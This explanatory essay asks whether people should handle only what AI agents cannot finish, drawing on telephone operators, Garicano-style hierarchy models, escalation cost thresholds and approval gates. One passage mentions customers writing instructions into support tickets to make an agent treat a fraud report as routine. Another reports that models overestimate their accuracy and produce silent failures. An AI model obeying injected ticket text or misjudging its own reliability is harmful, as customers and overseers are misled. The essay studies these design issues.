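# Should people handle only what AI agents cannot? Human escalation and the example of telephone operators

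## How telephone exchanges divided calls between machines and operators

Companies that use AI agents have to decide which cases should still reach a person. One common answer is that people should get only the cases the agents cannot finish. The telephone industry looks like a precedent, because when exchanges began to switch calls automatically, human operators stayed on to handle the calls the machines left over. Whether this is a good model for AI agents depends first on how the telephone companies divided the work.

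An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's order database, with little or no human direction between steps. Escalation means passing a case or decision from an automated system to a person (or to a stronger system, where stated). An exception is a case that the automated process does not complete by itself, either because it failed or because it lacks the authority. Telephone exchanges produced both kinds. Some calls reached an operator because something had gone wrong, but many others did so while all the equipment was working, because they needed someone's consent or a charge that no machine of the time could calculate.

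### The work of a manual operator

The first American telephone exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878. For the next four decades, operators, almost all of them young women, connected nearly every call in the country by plugging cords into a switchboard. *Telephone Service* (1921), a US government guide from the Bureau of Standards, describes the steps. The caller lifted the receiver, which signalled the exchange. The operator answered, took the number, found the terminal of the line wanted and tested whether it was busy. If it was free, she connected the two lines and rang the bell at the far end. If it was busy or nobody answered, she told the caller. When the conversation ended, she disconnected the lines.

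In larger places, two operators usually shared a local call. An "A" operator answered the caller and passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other party and completed the connection. An A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour at peak times, and a B operator handled 800 to 1,000, according to a 1947 government bulletin cited in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

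Besides connecting calls, the A operator monitored them, timed them and wrote the tickets from which the company prepared its bills. On lines where the subscriber paid for each completed local call, she pressed a key to advance a counter just before she disconnected. Toll calls, long-distance calls that the company charged separately from local service, needed a ticket with the time written or stamped on it.

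Operators also did much more for people than look up numbers. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), an operator in the early decades knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. If someone did not answer, she would try to find him around town, and if that failed, she took a message and rang again later. She made wake-up calls and gave out the weather and sports scores. In an emergency, a subscriber could just pick up the handset and she would call the police or a doctor.

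### What the Strowger switch replaced

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic telephone switch in 1889. According to industry lore, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and steered Strowger's customers to him. The first exchange to use the system commercially opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892.

The system put a dial on the customer's telephone. The caller pulled the dial round to a stop and let go. As the dial returned, it interrupted the current on the line once for a 1, twice for a 2 and so on, up to ten times for a 0. Each interruption moved a switch at the exchange one step. The last switch in the chain, the connector, could reach 100 lines, whose terminals were arranged in ten rows of ten. The second-to-last digit lifted the connector's contacts to a row, and the last digit turned them along it, so line 62 was at the second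 terminal of the sixth row.

Larger exchanges put switches called selectors in front of the connector. When a caller in an exchange of 10,000 lines dialled 4562, the 4 raised a first selector to its fourth level. The selector then turned by itself until it found a free trunk, a line leading to the next switch, before the caller had time to dial the next digit. The 5 worked a second selector in the same way, which led to a connector serving the hundred lines that began with 45. The 6 and the 2 moved that connector to line 4562.

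The connector also did the operator's testing and ringing. An extra wire carried a guarding voltage whenever a line was in use. If the line was free, the connector rang it and played the caller a ringing tone; if it was busy, the caller heard a series of buzzes. When every trunk on a selector's level was occupied, the selector ran past the last terminal and closed a contact that sent the caller a busy tone. The exchange could also do the simplest kind of billing. On individual lines charged by the call, the current changed direction when the other party answered, which advanced the counter.

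Early automatic exchanges handled local calls. They did not try every call and pass the ones they could not complete, such as collect calls or calls to busy lines, to an operator. When a local line was busy, the caller heard a tone, and no operator learned of the call. The caller could hang up and try again or dial an operator for help.

Collect calls and repeated attempts on busy circuits were part of long-distance service, which stayed manual much longer. In 1921 a customer of an automatic exchange who wanted to call another city dialled 0 and reached a recording operator, who wrote the details of the call on a ticket. In a large office a messenger or a pneumatic tube then carried the ticket to the operator who had the right lines in front of her. According to the Bureau of Standards, toll charges depended on time and distance, so somebody had to time every connection, and for this reason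 "manual toll switchboards are regularly a part of the automatic system."

Cost also shaped the work. Companies built enough local plant for calls to go through with very little delay. Long-distance lines were so expensive that companies kept them as full as they could and let callers wait at busy hours, so someone had to manage the queue. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) define the work that mechanical switching replaced as connecting local calls only.

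### Why some calls still needed a person

Most of the calls that stayed with operators did so for reasons other than a broken switch. Signal lamps and bells in the exchange showed attendants which device had failed, and the companies hired maintenance staff to look after the equipment.

One of the operator's tasks was to obtain consent. The person who answers a collect call pays for it, so somebody has to ask whether they agree. On a person-to-person call, the caller pays only if a named individual comes to the telephone, so somebody has to find out who has answered. These calls needed an operator even though nothing had failed. If an exchange had simply put a collect call through, the connection would have worked, but nobody would have agreed to pay for it.

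In 1969 the Bell System, the group of companies that served most American telephones, introduced the Traffic Service Position System (TSPS), a set of computer-controlled operator consoles. According to the Bell System Technical Journal's *Traffic Service Position System No. 1* (1979), customers could dial their own operator-assisted calls, while the equipment recorded the numbers and timed the conversation. On a collect call, the machinery could therefore do the switching and timing, leaving the operator to talk to the two parties. By 1979, Bell engineers were already planning to automate that job.

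In the 1921 exchange, operators also handled some calls because of billing. Where several households shared one line and paid by the call, an operator had to write a ticket for each call. The company connected those lines to a manual switchboard, so an operator took every call made from them. Operators took calls from payphones without automatic coin collectors too, because somebody had to check that the caller had put in the money. The company assigned all these calls to operators in advance, by type of line, rather than after the automatic equipment had tried and failed to connect them.

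A call to a wrong or dead number was closer to a real failure. When someone dialed a number that was out of service or had never existed, the telephone company diverted the call to an operator or a recording, which was called intercept. Companies waited before reassigning a discontinued number so that the new customer would not get the old one's calls, and they might hold back a changed business number for more than a year. The Bell System Technical Journal's *Automatic Intercept System* (1974) reports that on average about 15 percent of available numbers were on intercept, and that some 3,500 Bell operators spent their time answering these calls.

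Most dial exchanges sorted intercepted calls into three classes. "Regular" intercept covered recently discontinued numbers that had a replacement. These calls went straight to an operator, who asked what number the caller wanted, looked it up in a printed list reissued every day, and read out the new one. "Machine" intercept covered discontinued numbers with no replacement, numbers that had never been assigned, and those that did not exist in that exchange. The caller heard a recording first and reached an operator only by staying on the line. "Trouble" intercept was for essential customers whose lines were temporarily out of order. Those calls went to a special switchboard, where an operator had instructions for reaching the customer by another route.

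Intercept worked because the company knew in advance which numbers were out of service and could arrange to divert calls to them. It worked badly for people who had misdialled. The operator had to ask callers what number they wanted, and these callers gave the number they had meant to dial. She found no entry for it, told the caller it was a working number and asked him to dial again. Machine intercept was worse for these callers, who heard a recording that the number was not in service before the operator told them it was working.

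If wrong digits fall at random and 15 percent of numbers are on intercept, most wrong numbers ring a stranger's telephone rather than reaching intercept. The exchange rang that line, connected the call when the stranger answered and, where the caller paid by the call, counted it as complete. Only the two people on the line could tell that the number was wrong, because the equipment handled the call like any other.

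Operators also had to retry toll calls when circuits were short. Telephone Tribute's *Survey of Telephone Switching*, a technical history of Bell equipment, describes how a large toll office handled these calls. The operator who took the request wrote the ticket and made the first attempt. If the line or circuit was busy, she tried once more. If that failed too, she sent the ticket to a specialist, called the TX operator, who made all later attempts. Each TX position took the delayed calls for particular groups of circuits, which spread the load evenly.

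The caller did not have to wait on the line meanwhile. In 1921 a recording operator who could not get a prompt connection told the customer that she would call back. If the customer's line was busy when the circuit came free, a special toll connector could stay on that line and seize it as soon as the other conversation ended. In this routine, a call that had failed a set number of times moved from one person to another. This is the pattern people usually have in mind when they cite telephone operators as a model for escalation, although no automatic switch had tried the call first.

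The remaining calls came from people who had decided they needed an operator's help. In the 1921 exchange, callers dialled a short code or 0 to reach assistance operators, who could complete a connection that had given the caller trouble. Some could also check whether a line that sounded busy really was. Information operators looked up numbers, but their job had shrunk because callers in an automatic exchange then dialled the number themselves. Operators still handled emergencies too, but callers now had to dial to reach them, whereas before they had only needed to lift the handset.

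Operators also handled some calls only because the changeover to automatic equipment was gradual. In a city with both automatic and manual exchanges, a customer on an automatic exchange might call a number on a manual one. Under the older arrangement, the caller dialed a code for an operator at the manual exchange and told her the number. Under the newer one, the caller dialed the number itself, the digits lit up on a panel in front of the operator, and she completed the call by hand.

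### How many operators the machines replaced

AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, was slow to adopt automatic switching. Its engineers had tested automatic equipment since the early 1900s and found that it was no better than manual switching on cost or service. By 1917 they had changed their minds, at least about large cities with several exchanges, and advised the regional companies to convert. They expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

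The best measure of what followed comes from the two studies by Feigenbaum and Gross. No complete list of conversions survived, so they built one from AT&T records and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers, which nearly always reported the date because people needed to know when to start dialling. They found 688 cities that had at least one conversion by April 1940. They counted telephone workers in each city using the full US censuses of 1910 to 1940. Their main estimates include only cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually converted all at once. That left about 2,850 cities, of which 261 had converted by the 1940 census.

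The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the number of operators in a city after its changeover with the change over the same years in cities that had not converted, allowing for city size and for trends within each state. Its weakness is that cities did not convert at random. Bigger ones converted first, so adjusting for size matters. The timing among similar cities looks partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, converted in 1939.

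In their 2021 study, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the natural logarithm of the number of operators fell by 0.443 after a changeover. That converts to a drop of about 36 percent in the number of operators, though they describe it as nearly 50 percent. By the same conversion, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by about 41 percent and the number aged 26 and over by about 28 percent. According to the 2024 study, the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mainly hired, fell by 50 to 80 percent.

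None of these figures cleanly tests the engineers' forecast, because the forecast concerned large cities and the main estimates come from small ones. But they consistently show that a substantial workforce of operators remained after the machines arrived, and that it was older than before. After a changeover, the share of operators aged 26 or more rose by about six percentage points, and operators' average age rose by about a year and a half.

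Feigenbaum and Gross interpret the change in age as a sign that the remaining calls were harder and needed more experienced operators. That is plausible, since long-distance and information work took more training than connecting local calls. But AT&T could also have ended up with older operators simply by hiring fewer beginners. According to its own memos, operator turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so it could shrink its staff this way whatever the work was like. The census counts are consistent with both explanations.

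Experience did not protect the women who already had the job either. For the 2024 study, Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. Operators in cities that converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, which reduced the share who stayed by roughly a third. Those aged 26 and over, who were the most likely to have made a career of the switchboard, were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

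### The other work tied to switching

The last manual exchange in the Bell System, on Santa Catalina Island off California, converted to automatic switching in June 1978, almost 90 years after Strowger's invention. The change took so long partly because markets differed in size. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. Manual switching became hard to run in big cities long before it did in small towns, and automatic equipment paid for itself first in the cities.

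Feigenbaum and Gross also argue that nearly everything the company did depended on the operator's switching, including billing, call monitoring, directories, telephone numbers, information and emergency services, and even the design of the handset. Replacing the operator meant finding a new arrangement for each of these. Cities with several exchanges, for instance, had identified each telephone by an exchange name and a number, and callers could not dial a name until engineers thought of printing letters beside the digits. Preparing a single exchange typically took two to three years.

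A small model in the paper shows why partial automation can be worse than none. A firm carries out several activities. Each has a task of its own, and all of them share one common task, which here is switching. Automating either task in an activity lowers its cost by α/2. The firm also saves β in an activity when both tasks are manual or both are automatic, because they fit together. Starting from an all-manual firm, automating only the common task gains α/2 and loses β in each activity. This pays only if α/2 is larger than β and the net gain covers the cost of the machine. Automating everything gains α in each activity and keeps the saving from fit, but the firm must buy equipment for every task. When fit matters a great deal and the machines are only slightly better than people, the firm does best to wait.

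Feigenbaum and Gross argue that operators' duties were fairly easy to separate when the time came, and that AT&T gave them to other workers. This answers a possible objection that switching was not special and that AT&T's real difficulty was having bundled several duties into one job. Their census figures are consistent with their answer. After a changeover, the number of female clerks in a city's telephone industry rose by about 10 percent and the number of mechanics by about 7 percent, and there were also more managers and service inspectors. All these groups were very small to begin with, however, and the census records occupations, not duties, so it cannot show that a particular task, such as writing tickets, moved from an operator to a clerk. The evidence for that comes mostly from company records and contemporary accounts.

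On this account, managers and engineers went through the operator's duties one by one and decided who or what would do each from then on. Operators were left with the work assigned to them, not with whatever the switches had tried and failed to do. A company that gives an AI agent the central step of someone's job has to make the same decisions about that person's other duties.

### Operator calls in the late 1970s

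By the end of the 1970s, callers could dial long-distance calls directly from almost any American telephone. The Bell System Technical Journal's 1979 overview of the consoles reports that about 15 percent of toll calls still went through an operator, or more than 13.1 million calls on an average business day. Operators also handled over 5.2 million other contacts a day, in which they gave assistance or identified the number a call came from. About 60,000 operators did this work.

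The 15 percent is a share of toll calls only. It would be a far smaller share of all calls, since most local calls by then involved no operator. The totals also suggest that the remaining calls took much longer to handle. They amount to about 300 contacts a day for each operator on the payroll, whereas an A operator at a manual switchboard had handled 200 to 300 calls in a single busy hour. The comparison is rough, because not everyone on the payroll worked every day and a busy hour had more calls than an average one.

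The journal lists person-to-person, collect, credit card, hotel and coin calls, as well as operator-dialled calls and certain international calls. Only the last two may have reached an operator because the customer could not dial them through. The rest needed an operator to establish who would pay or who had answered. Requests for help, the closest category in these figures to failed cases, were counted in the separate 5.2 million contacts. Even with number identification included, those made up little more than a quarter of all operator contacts.

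## The case for sending people only what the agent cannot finish

The simplest policy for AI agents is the exceptions-only rule, under which the agent attempts everything and people receive only the cases it cannot complete. Telephone companies, by contrast, sorted most operator calls by type before any switch had tried to connect them.

Much of the argument for this rule is that it saves staff time. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer requests a day and its agent handles 95 percent of them correctly. If a person spends five minutes checking each request, the checking takes about 833 hours a day, or roughly 120 people on seven-hour shifts. If people skip the 9,500 requests where a check would change nothing and see only the 500 the agent could not finish, the work takes about 42 hours, or six people.

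Those 9,500 customers would also have waited for a reviewer. In its guidance on agents, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists uniform oversight as a common mistake because it creates bottlenecks for routine tasks. AWS also warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if it needs an approval and no reviewer is available. It recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility, which is not quite the exceptions-only rule, but it makes the same objection to routine review.

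People's time may also do the most good on requests the agent cannot finish. Someone who rechecks a correct answer about delivery times adds nothing for the customer. If the same person instead spends five minutes on a request the agent has given up on, the customer may get an answer they would not otherwise have had.

### Taylor's exception principle

Managers made a similar argument long before computers. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, described the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he should initial or stamp to keep in close touch with the business. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager would instead receive only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or a standard. An assistant would first go through even these and point out the especially good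 and especially bad results. Taylor argued that the manager would then have time for broad policy and for studying the "character and fitness" of his most important men.

Taylor's principle is looser than the exceptions-only rule. Under it, a manager still received summaries covering every part of the business, so he could notice a workshop getting slowly worse even if nobody there had reported a failure. Someone other than the worker picked out the exceptions by comparing results with a standard. Under the exceptions-only rule, an AI agent often has to pick out its own exceptions, and nobody has to look at the rest of its work.

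### Garicano's model of a knowledge hierarchy

The economist Luis Garicano later worked out when a firm does best to organise itself as Taylor advised. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, concludes that when it is costly to find out who can solve a problem, production workers should learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others up to specialists, who learn to solve the rarer or harder ones. If finding out cost nothing, a firm could send every problem straight to the right expert.

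This reasoning fits AI agents better than it fits most operator calls. A telephone exchange could easily match calls to operators, because the line or the dialled code usually showed that a call needed one. But when a customer writes to a company about a missing refund, the company may not know how hard the case is until someone has tried to solve it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) sets out a simple version of the model. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Each task contains one problem, whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A worker solves the problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so a worker with z = 0.8 solves 80 percent of problems. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

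A worker who cannot solve a problem may ask a more knowledgeable person, the solver. Each question takes up a share h of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. A team of n workers fails on n × (1 − z) problems and sends all of them to her. The firm adds workers until her time is full, which happens when

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

If each question takes a tenth of the solver's time (h = 0.1) and the workers have z = 0.8, one solver can support 50 workers. They solve 40 of their 50 problems and send her the other 10. If her own knowledge is 0.95, she solves 7.5 of those 10 on average. If she had spent her time on a task of her own, she would have produced only 0.95 units.

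With the same numbers, a solver who had to review every task, at a tenth of her time each, could support only 10 workers. They would leave two problems unsolved, and she would solve 1.5 of them on average, compared with 7.5 when she sees only the problems workers cannot solve. If she sees only those problems and the workers' knowledge rises from 0.8 to 0.9, they fail half as often and she can support 100 of them.

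Some firms seem to work this way. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested Garicano's idea in a laboratory, where members of a group chose what knowledge to acquire and how to use it. When production needed diverse knowledge, the efficient arrangement was for one member to acquire the rare knowledge and be available to help the others. Most groups eventually adopted this arrangement, but some settled on an inefficient one. The experiment is better evidence that people can find this division of labour than that it suits a company with AI agents.

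### When the workers are AI agents

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model. A firm can use computing power to run as many agents as it can pay for, all with the same level of knowledge. An agent can do a worker's job or a solver's. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so the number of people limits how many agents can get human help.

The result depends on how good the agents are. "Basic" agents know as much as the people who were workers before AI arrived. They take over routine work, and some human workers become solvers. The most knowledgeable people support AI agents. This is the exceptions-only rule, and in the model, competition leads firms to adopt it.

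"Advanced" agents know as much as the people who used to be solvers. They become a cheap source of help with hard problems, and the less knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. Some people now try a task first and pass it to an AI agent when they fail. Only people who know more than the agents still work as solvers, and there are fewer human solvers than before.

In the model, a solver's wage measures how much her help is worth. A solver who supports AI agents earns n × (z − a), where a is the agents' knowledge, z is hers and n is the number of agents she can support. With the earlier figures, a solver with z = 0.95 who supports 50 agents at a = 0.8 earns 50 × 0.15, or 7.5 units of output. If the agents improve to 0.9, she can support 100 of them but knows only 0.05 more than they do, so she earns 5. At 0.94 she could support about 167 agents and would earn about 1.7. As the agents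 improve, she can support more of them, but her lead shrinks by a larger proportion, so her wage falls. The claim that people are worth most where the automation is weakest therefore holds only if they are also clearly better than the agent at the cases it fails on.

Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when agents can act alone than when AI can only advise people. The least knowledgeable people tend to do better when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their work. Basic agents that act alone leave them worse off, since they compete with AI for routine work and have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers for help. The model therefore supports the exceptions-only rule as a way to raise total output, but not as a way to make everyone better off.

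They acknowledge that their evidence from real firms is anecdotal. For instance, merger lawyers surveyed in 2022 reported that AI had taken over routine work such as document review and that junior lawyers had moved towards legal analysis and dealing with clients.

The model is also limited because it ranks all knowledge on one scale, so anyone who knows more than the agent can solve everything the agent can, and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each problem two dimensions. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for knowledge of company policy and 0.4 for understanding people, while a support worker scores 0.5 and 0.8. Neither can resolve a dispute that requires 0.8 for policy and 0.7 for people alone, but they can resolve it together. On this view, a company can gain by having people and agents combine what they know, and it may lose that gain if the agent drops out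 when the case moves to a person.

### When an escalation is worth its cost

Garicano's model explains why a firm would reserve experts for exceptions, but it assumes that workers always know when they are stuck. An AI agent often has an answer that is probably right, and someone has to decide how likely it must be to be right before the agent acts on it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for this decision.

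Let p be the agent's chance of being right. A human review costs c, which covers the person's time and effort. An uncaught error costs w, which is larger than c. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it escalates, the cost is c. Escalating is cheaper when

(1 − p) × w > c, or p < 1 − c/w.

An agent should hand a case to a person when its estimated chance of being right is below the escalation threshold, 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of a review and w is the cost of an uncaught error. If a review costs $4 and an uncaught error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 4/40, or 90 percent. An agent that is 85 percent sure should escalate, because acting has an expected cost of $6 and a review costs $4. At 95 percent it should act, because the expected cost of acting falls to $2.

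DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct. They also treat the person's decision as correct by definition. That makes sense in their experiments, where the models had to predict decisions people had made, but less sense for a support worker who takes over a failed refund and may also get it wrong.

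Their derivation extends easily to people who make mistakes, although the paper itself does not take this step. Suppose the person errs with probability q, and that such an error also costs w. Escalating now costs c + q × w, and it is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × w > c + q × w, or p < 1 − q − c/w.

If the person is wrong 5 percent of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 90 to 85 percent. An agent that is 87 percent sure should now act, because the expected cost is $5.20 if it acts and $6 if it escalates. The $6 is made up of $4 for the review and $2 for the chance that the person makes a mistake.

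The formula is equivalent to escalating when the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds the person's by more than c/w. For very costly errors, that margin is close to zero. If an error costs $400 instead of $40, c/w is only 1 percent, and the decision depends almost entirely on which of the two is less likely to be wrong.

| Cost of a review (c) | Cost of an error (w) | Person's error rate (q) | Escalate when p is below |
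|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $40 | 0% | 90% |
| $4 | $40 | 5% | 85% |
| $4 | $400 | 5% | 94% |
| $8 | $40 | 10% | 70% |

The last row shows how a poor handoff can change the threshold. The handoff is when and how a case passes from the agent to a person, including the information that comes with it. A person who receives no record of what the agent has already tried needs longer to deal with the case and is more likely to get it wrong. In this row, both the review cost and the person's error rate have doubled, and the threshold has dropped to 70 percent.

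A company with bad handoffs should still repair them, even if it escalates less in the meantime. Suppose the agent is 75 percent sure. Escalating would cost $6 with a good handoff but costs $12 with the poor one, so the agent should act, at an expected cost of $10. Lowering the threshold for acting saves $2 on this case, and repairing the handoff would save another $4.

Using a single value of q is also a simplification. A case that is hard for the agent may well be hard for a person too. If so, q is highest where p is lowest, and a person could add less than the agent's low confidence suggests.

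### How developers decide when an agent should escalate

The cost rule needs an estimate of p for every case. Developers' guides and instructions mostly use simpler signals in its place.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which the company says is based on customers' deployments, recommends limiting an agent's retries or actions. For example, an agent that still cannot understand what a customer wants after several attempts should transfer the case to a person. Toll operators followed a similar rule for busy circuits. The guide also recommends human oversight for high-risk actions such as large refunds, at least until the business using the agent has more confidence in it, but this involves a person even when nothing has failed.

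Low confidence is another common reason to escalate. In *How to Build an AI Support Agent*, the software engineer Tech With RJ (2026) describes a system he built to answer support tickets from a supplied set of documentation, which placed 9th of 1,349 entries in a hackathon. Before the language model writes anything, ordinary program code checks the ticket for warning signs and measures how well the retrieved passages match it. The code then escalates the ticket, sends a standard refusal or lets the model draft an answer. Two AI judges review drafts that look risky or overlap little with the documentation, and a third decides if they disagree.

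He kept the decision away from the language model because a customer could write instructions into a ticket that make the model treat a fraud report as routine. The same ticket might also get a different decision after a model update, and a model that both decides and answers tends to favour answering. His aim was otherwise close to the exceptions-only rule: the agent would handle common questions in seconds and free the staff for harder work. He made an exception for sensitive tickets, such as a report of a stolen card, where he thought a confident wrong answer was worse than none.

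The clearest reason for an agent to hand a request to a person is that it lacks permission to complete it, because the agent does not need to judge its own accuracy. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents in simulated companies, includes full written policies for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. All three require the agent to transfer a customer "if and only if" it cannot handle the request within the scope of its actions. The agent does this by calling a software tool named transfer_to_human_agents and sending a fixed message that asks the customer to hold. For instance, the airline's agent must transfer a passenger who wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it.

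The policies also require the agent to refuse some requests rather than escalate them. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the agent has to turn down such a request without transferring it. Under the policy, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers on a booking, so sending that request to a person would take up staff time without changing the answer.

The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) has a still stricter policy. The agent may offer a transfer only if it absolutely has to and is sure that no permitted action would help. A customer who wants a person for something the agent can handle must normally ask four times. Researchers wrote these policies to test agents, so they are not evidence of what real airlines and banks do. They do show that the rule, when written out in full, requires a justification for every transfer but not for an attempt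 by the agent.

### Klarna's staffing

There is much less evidence on how such a rule affects a company's staff than advice on how to build it. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which Ide and Talamàs cite as having automated more than 700 customer service roles with OpenAI's models. But Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. This is an estimate of workload, and it does not establish how many people lost their jobs or how well the assistant resolved the cases.

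In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. One company's reversal is weak evidence about the exceptions-only rule in general, particularly since Klarna did not publish the error rates or costs that would show whether its agent escalated too little.

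The cost rule suggests how a company could make this mistake. Savings in wages appear in the accounts immediately, while the cost of bad answers comes later, through repeat complaints and lost customers, and is harder to measure. Suppose an error costs $40 but managers estimate $16. If each review costs $4 and reviewers make no mistakes, the managers will set the threshold at 75 percent when it should be 90. The agent will then keep many cases it should hand over, and for a while the company will appear to be saving money.

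### What the rule depends on

The exceptions-only rule works only if someone or something recognises the failures. In Garicano's model, a worker who cannot solve a problem produces nothing and asks for help. She never hands in a wrong answer believing it to be right. An AI agent can make this mistake, and the result is a silent failure, a wrong or harmful outcome that the automated system treats as a success and so does not escalate. Misdialled calls that rang a stranger's telephone were silent failures. If the agent mistakes 100 of the 500 daily failures in the opening example for successes, 100 customers a day get a wrong result, and the company learns of it only if they complain.

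Overconfidence has a similar effect on the cost rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overestimates its accuracy by a fixed amount effectively lowers its threshold by the same amount. With a threshold of 90 percent and an overestimate of five points, the agent hands over a case only when its true chance of being right is below 85 percent. Most of the models they tested overestimated their accuracy.

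The person must also be able to take the case over. In the model, a solver hears the problem, spends a fixed amount of time on it and either knows the answer or does not. A support worker also needs to know what the customer asked for, what the agent has done, what failed and what is still possible. The agent may have changed the case before giving up, for instance by cancelling an order. The person then has to deal with both the original request and the consequences of the failed attempt.

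Finally, someone has to be free to take the case. Garicano's formula fills all of the solver's time at the average failure rate, so a company that follows it closely has nobody to spare. The six people in the opening example can handle 500 cases a day. If a faulty update doubles the agent's failure rate to 10 percent, 1,000 cases arrive, and half the customers are still waiting when the shift ends.

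## The case for human decisions on high-stakes actions and for customers who ask

The exceptions-only rule sets no limit on the agent's authority. A company that trusted its agent completely could let it issue any refund and close any account, and only failures would reach a person. Some critics argue that people should decide on actions that are irreversible or costly, or that affect someone's rights, even when the agent would decide correctly. Others argue that customers should be able to reach a person by asking, as telephone callers could by dialling 0, without having to show that the automation failed.

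### Why a correct action may still need approval

The cost rule provides part of the argument for keeping decisions with people. If a review costs $4 and a mistaken payment costs $4,000, an agent should escalate any payment it is less than 99.9 percent likely to get right, so even an agent that is right 99.5 percent of the time should pass the payment to a person. But this reason no longer applies once the agent's reliability exceeds the threshold, and OpenAI accordingly treats human oversight of high-risk actions as temporary.

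Some actions need a person's consent or authority however accurate the agent is, as with the collect calls that operators handled. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, gives an example in which nothing goes wrong but people still have to approve a payment. An agent working on a refund case drafts a reply and proposes a credit above the company's limit, so it asks for a review. The reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree before the company pays.

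Shahid and colleagues want software to record "I should not decide this" separately from a timeout, a failure or low confidence. If a company counts every transfer to a person as a failure, its managers will try to reduce the number of transfers and may remove reviews that they had good reason to require.

People can also give authority in advance. A manager who lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 has already approved them all, much as telephone companies decided beforehand which types of call needed an operator. Under the argument from authority, someone entitled to decide must approve important actions, but they can do so beforehand. A person is needed at the time if whoever set the limits did not foresee the case, or if the consent has to come from someone else, such as a customer whose booking the agent is about to cancel.

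### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a pause that ordinary program code puts between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. Suppose an agent calls a tool that issues refunds, supplying the order number and the amount. Before running the tool, the code checks the amount against a limit. The refund goes through if the amount is under the limit; otherwise the code holds the request for a person to approve, change or refuse. The agent receives the answer and continues.

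To decide which actions need a check, OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can make changes or only read data, whether the changes are reversible, what account permissions the tool needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or a handoff to a person.

Because the rating belongs to the tool, the gate works even when the agent is confident and wrong. But a refund tool has the same rating for a $5 refund as for a $5,000 one unless the developer also sets a limit on the amount.

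### How often people approve, interrupt and answer questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, users had to approve each action unless they had changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

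Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something needs correcting. It also acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

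Watching was practical because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and probably few users watched one of those from start to finish.

The agent also stops by itself to consult the user, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude, its language model, classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons were these:

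| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
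| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Few of the agent's stops look like failures. In 59 percent of them, the agent offered a choice, asked what a request meant or sought approval, when it could have guessed and carried on. Programmers therefore already do more than the exceptions-only rule describes, since they answer the agent's questions during the work as well as taking over when it fails.

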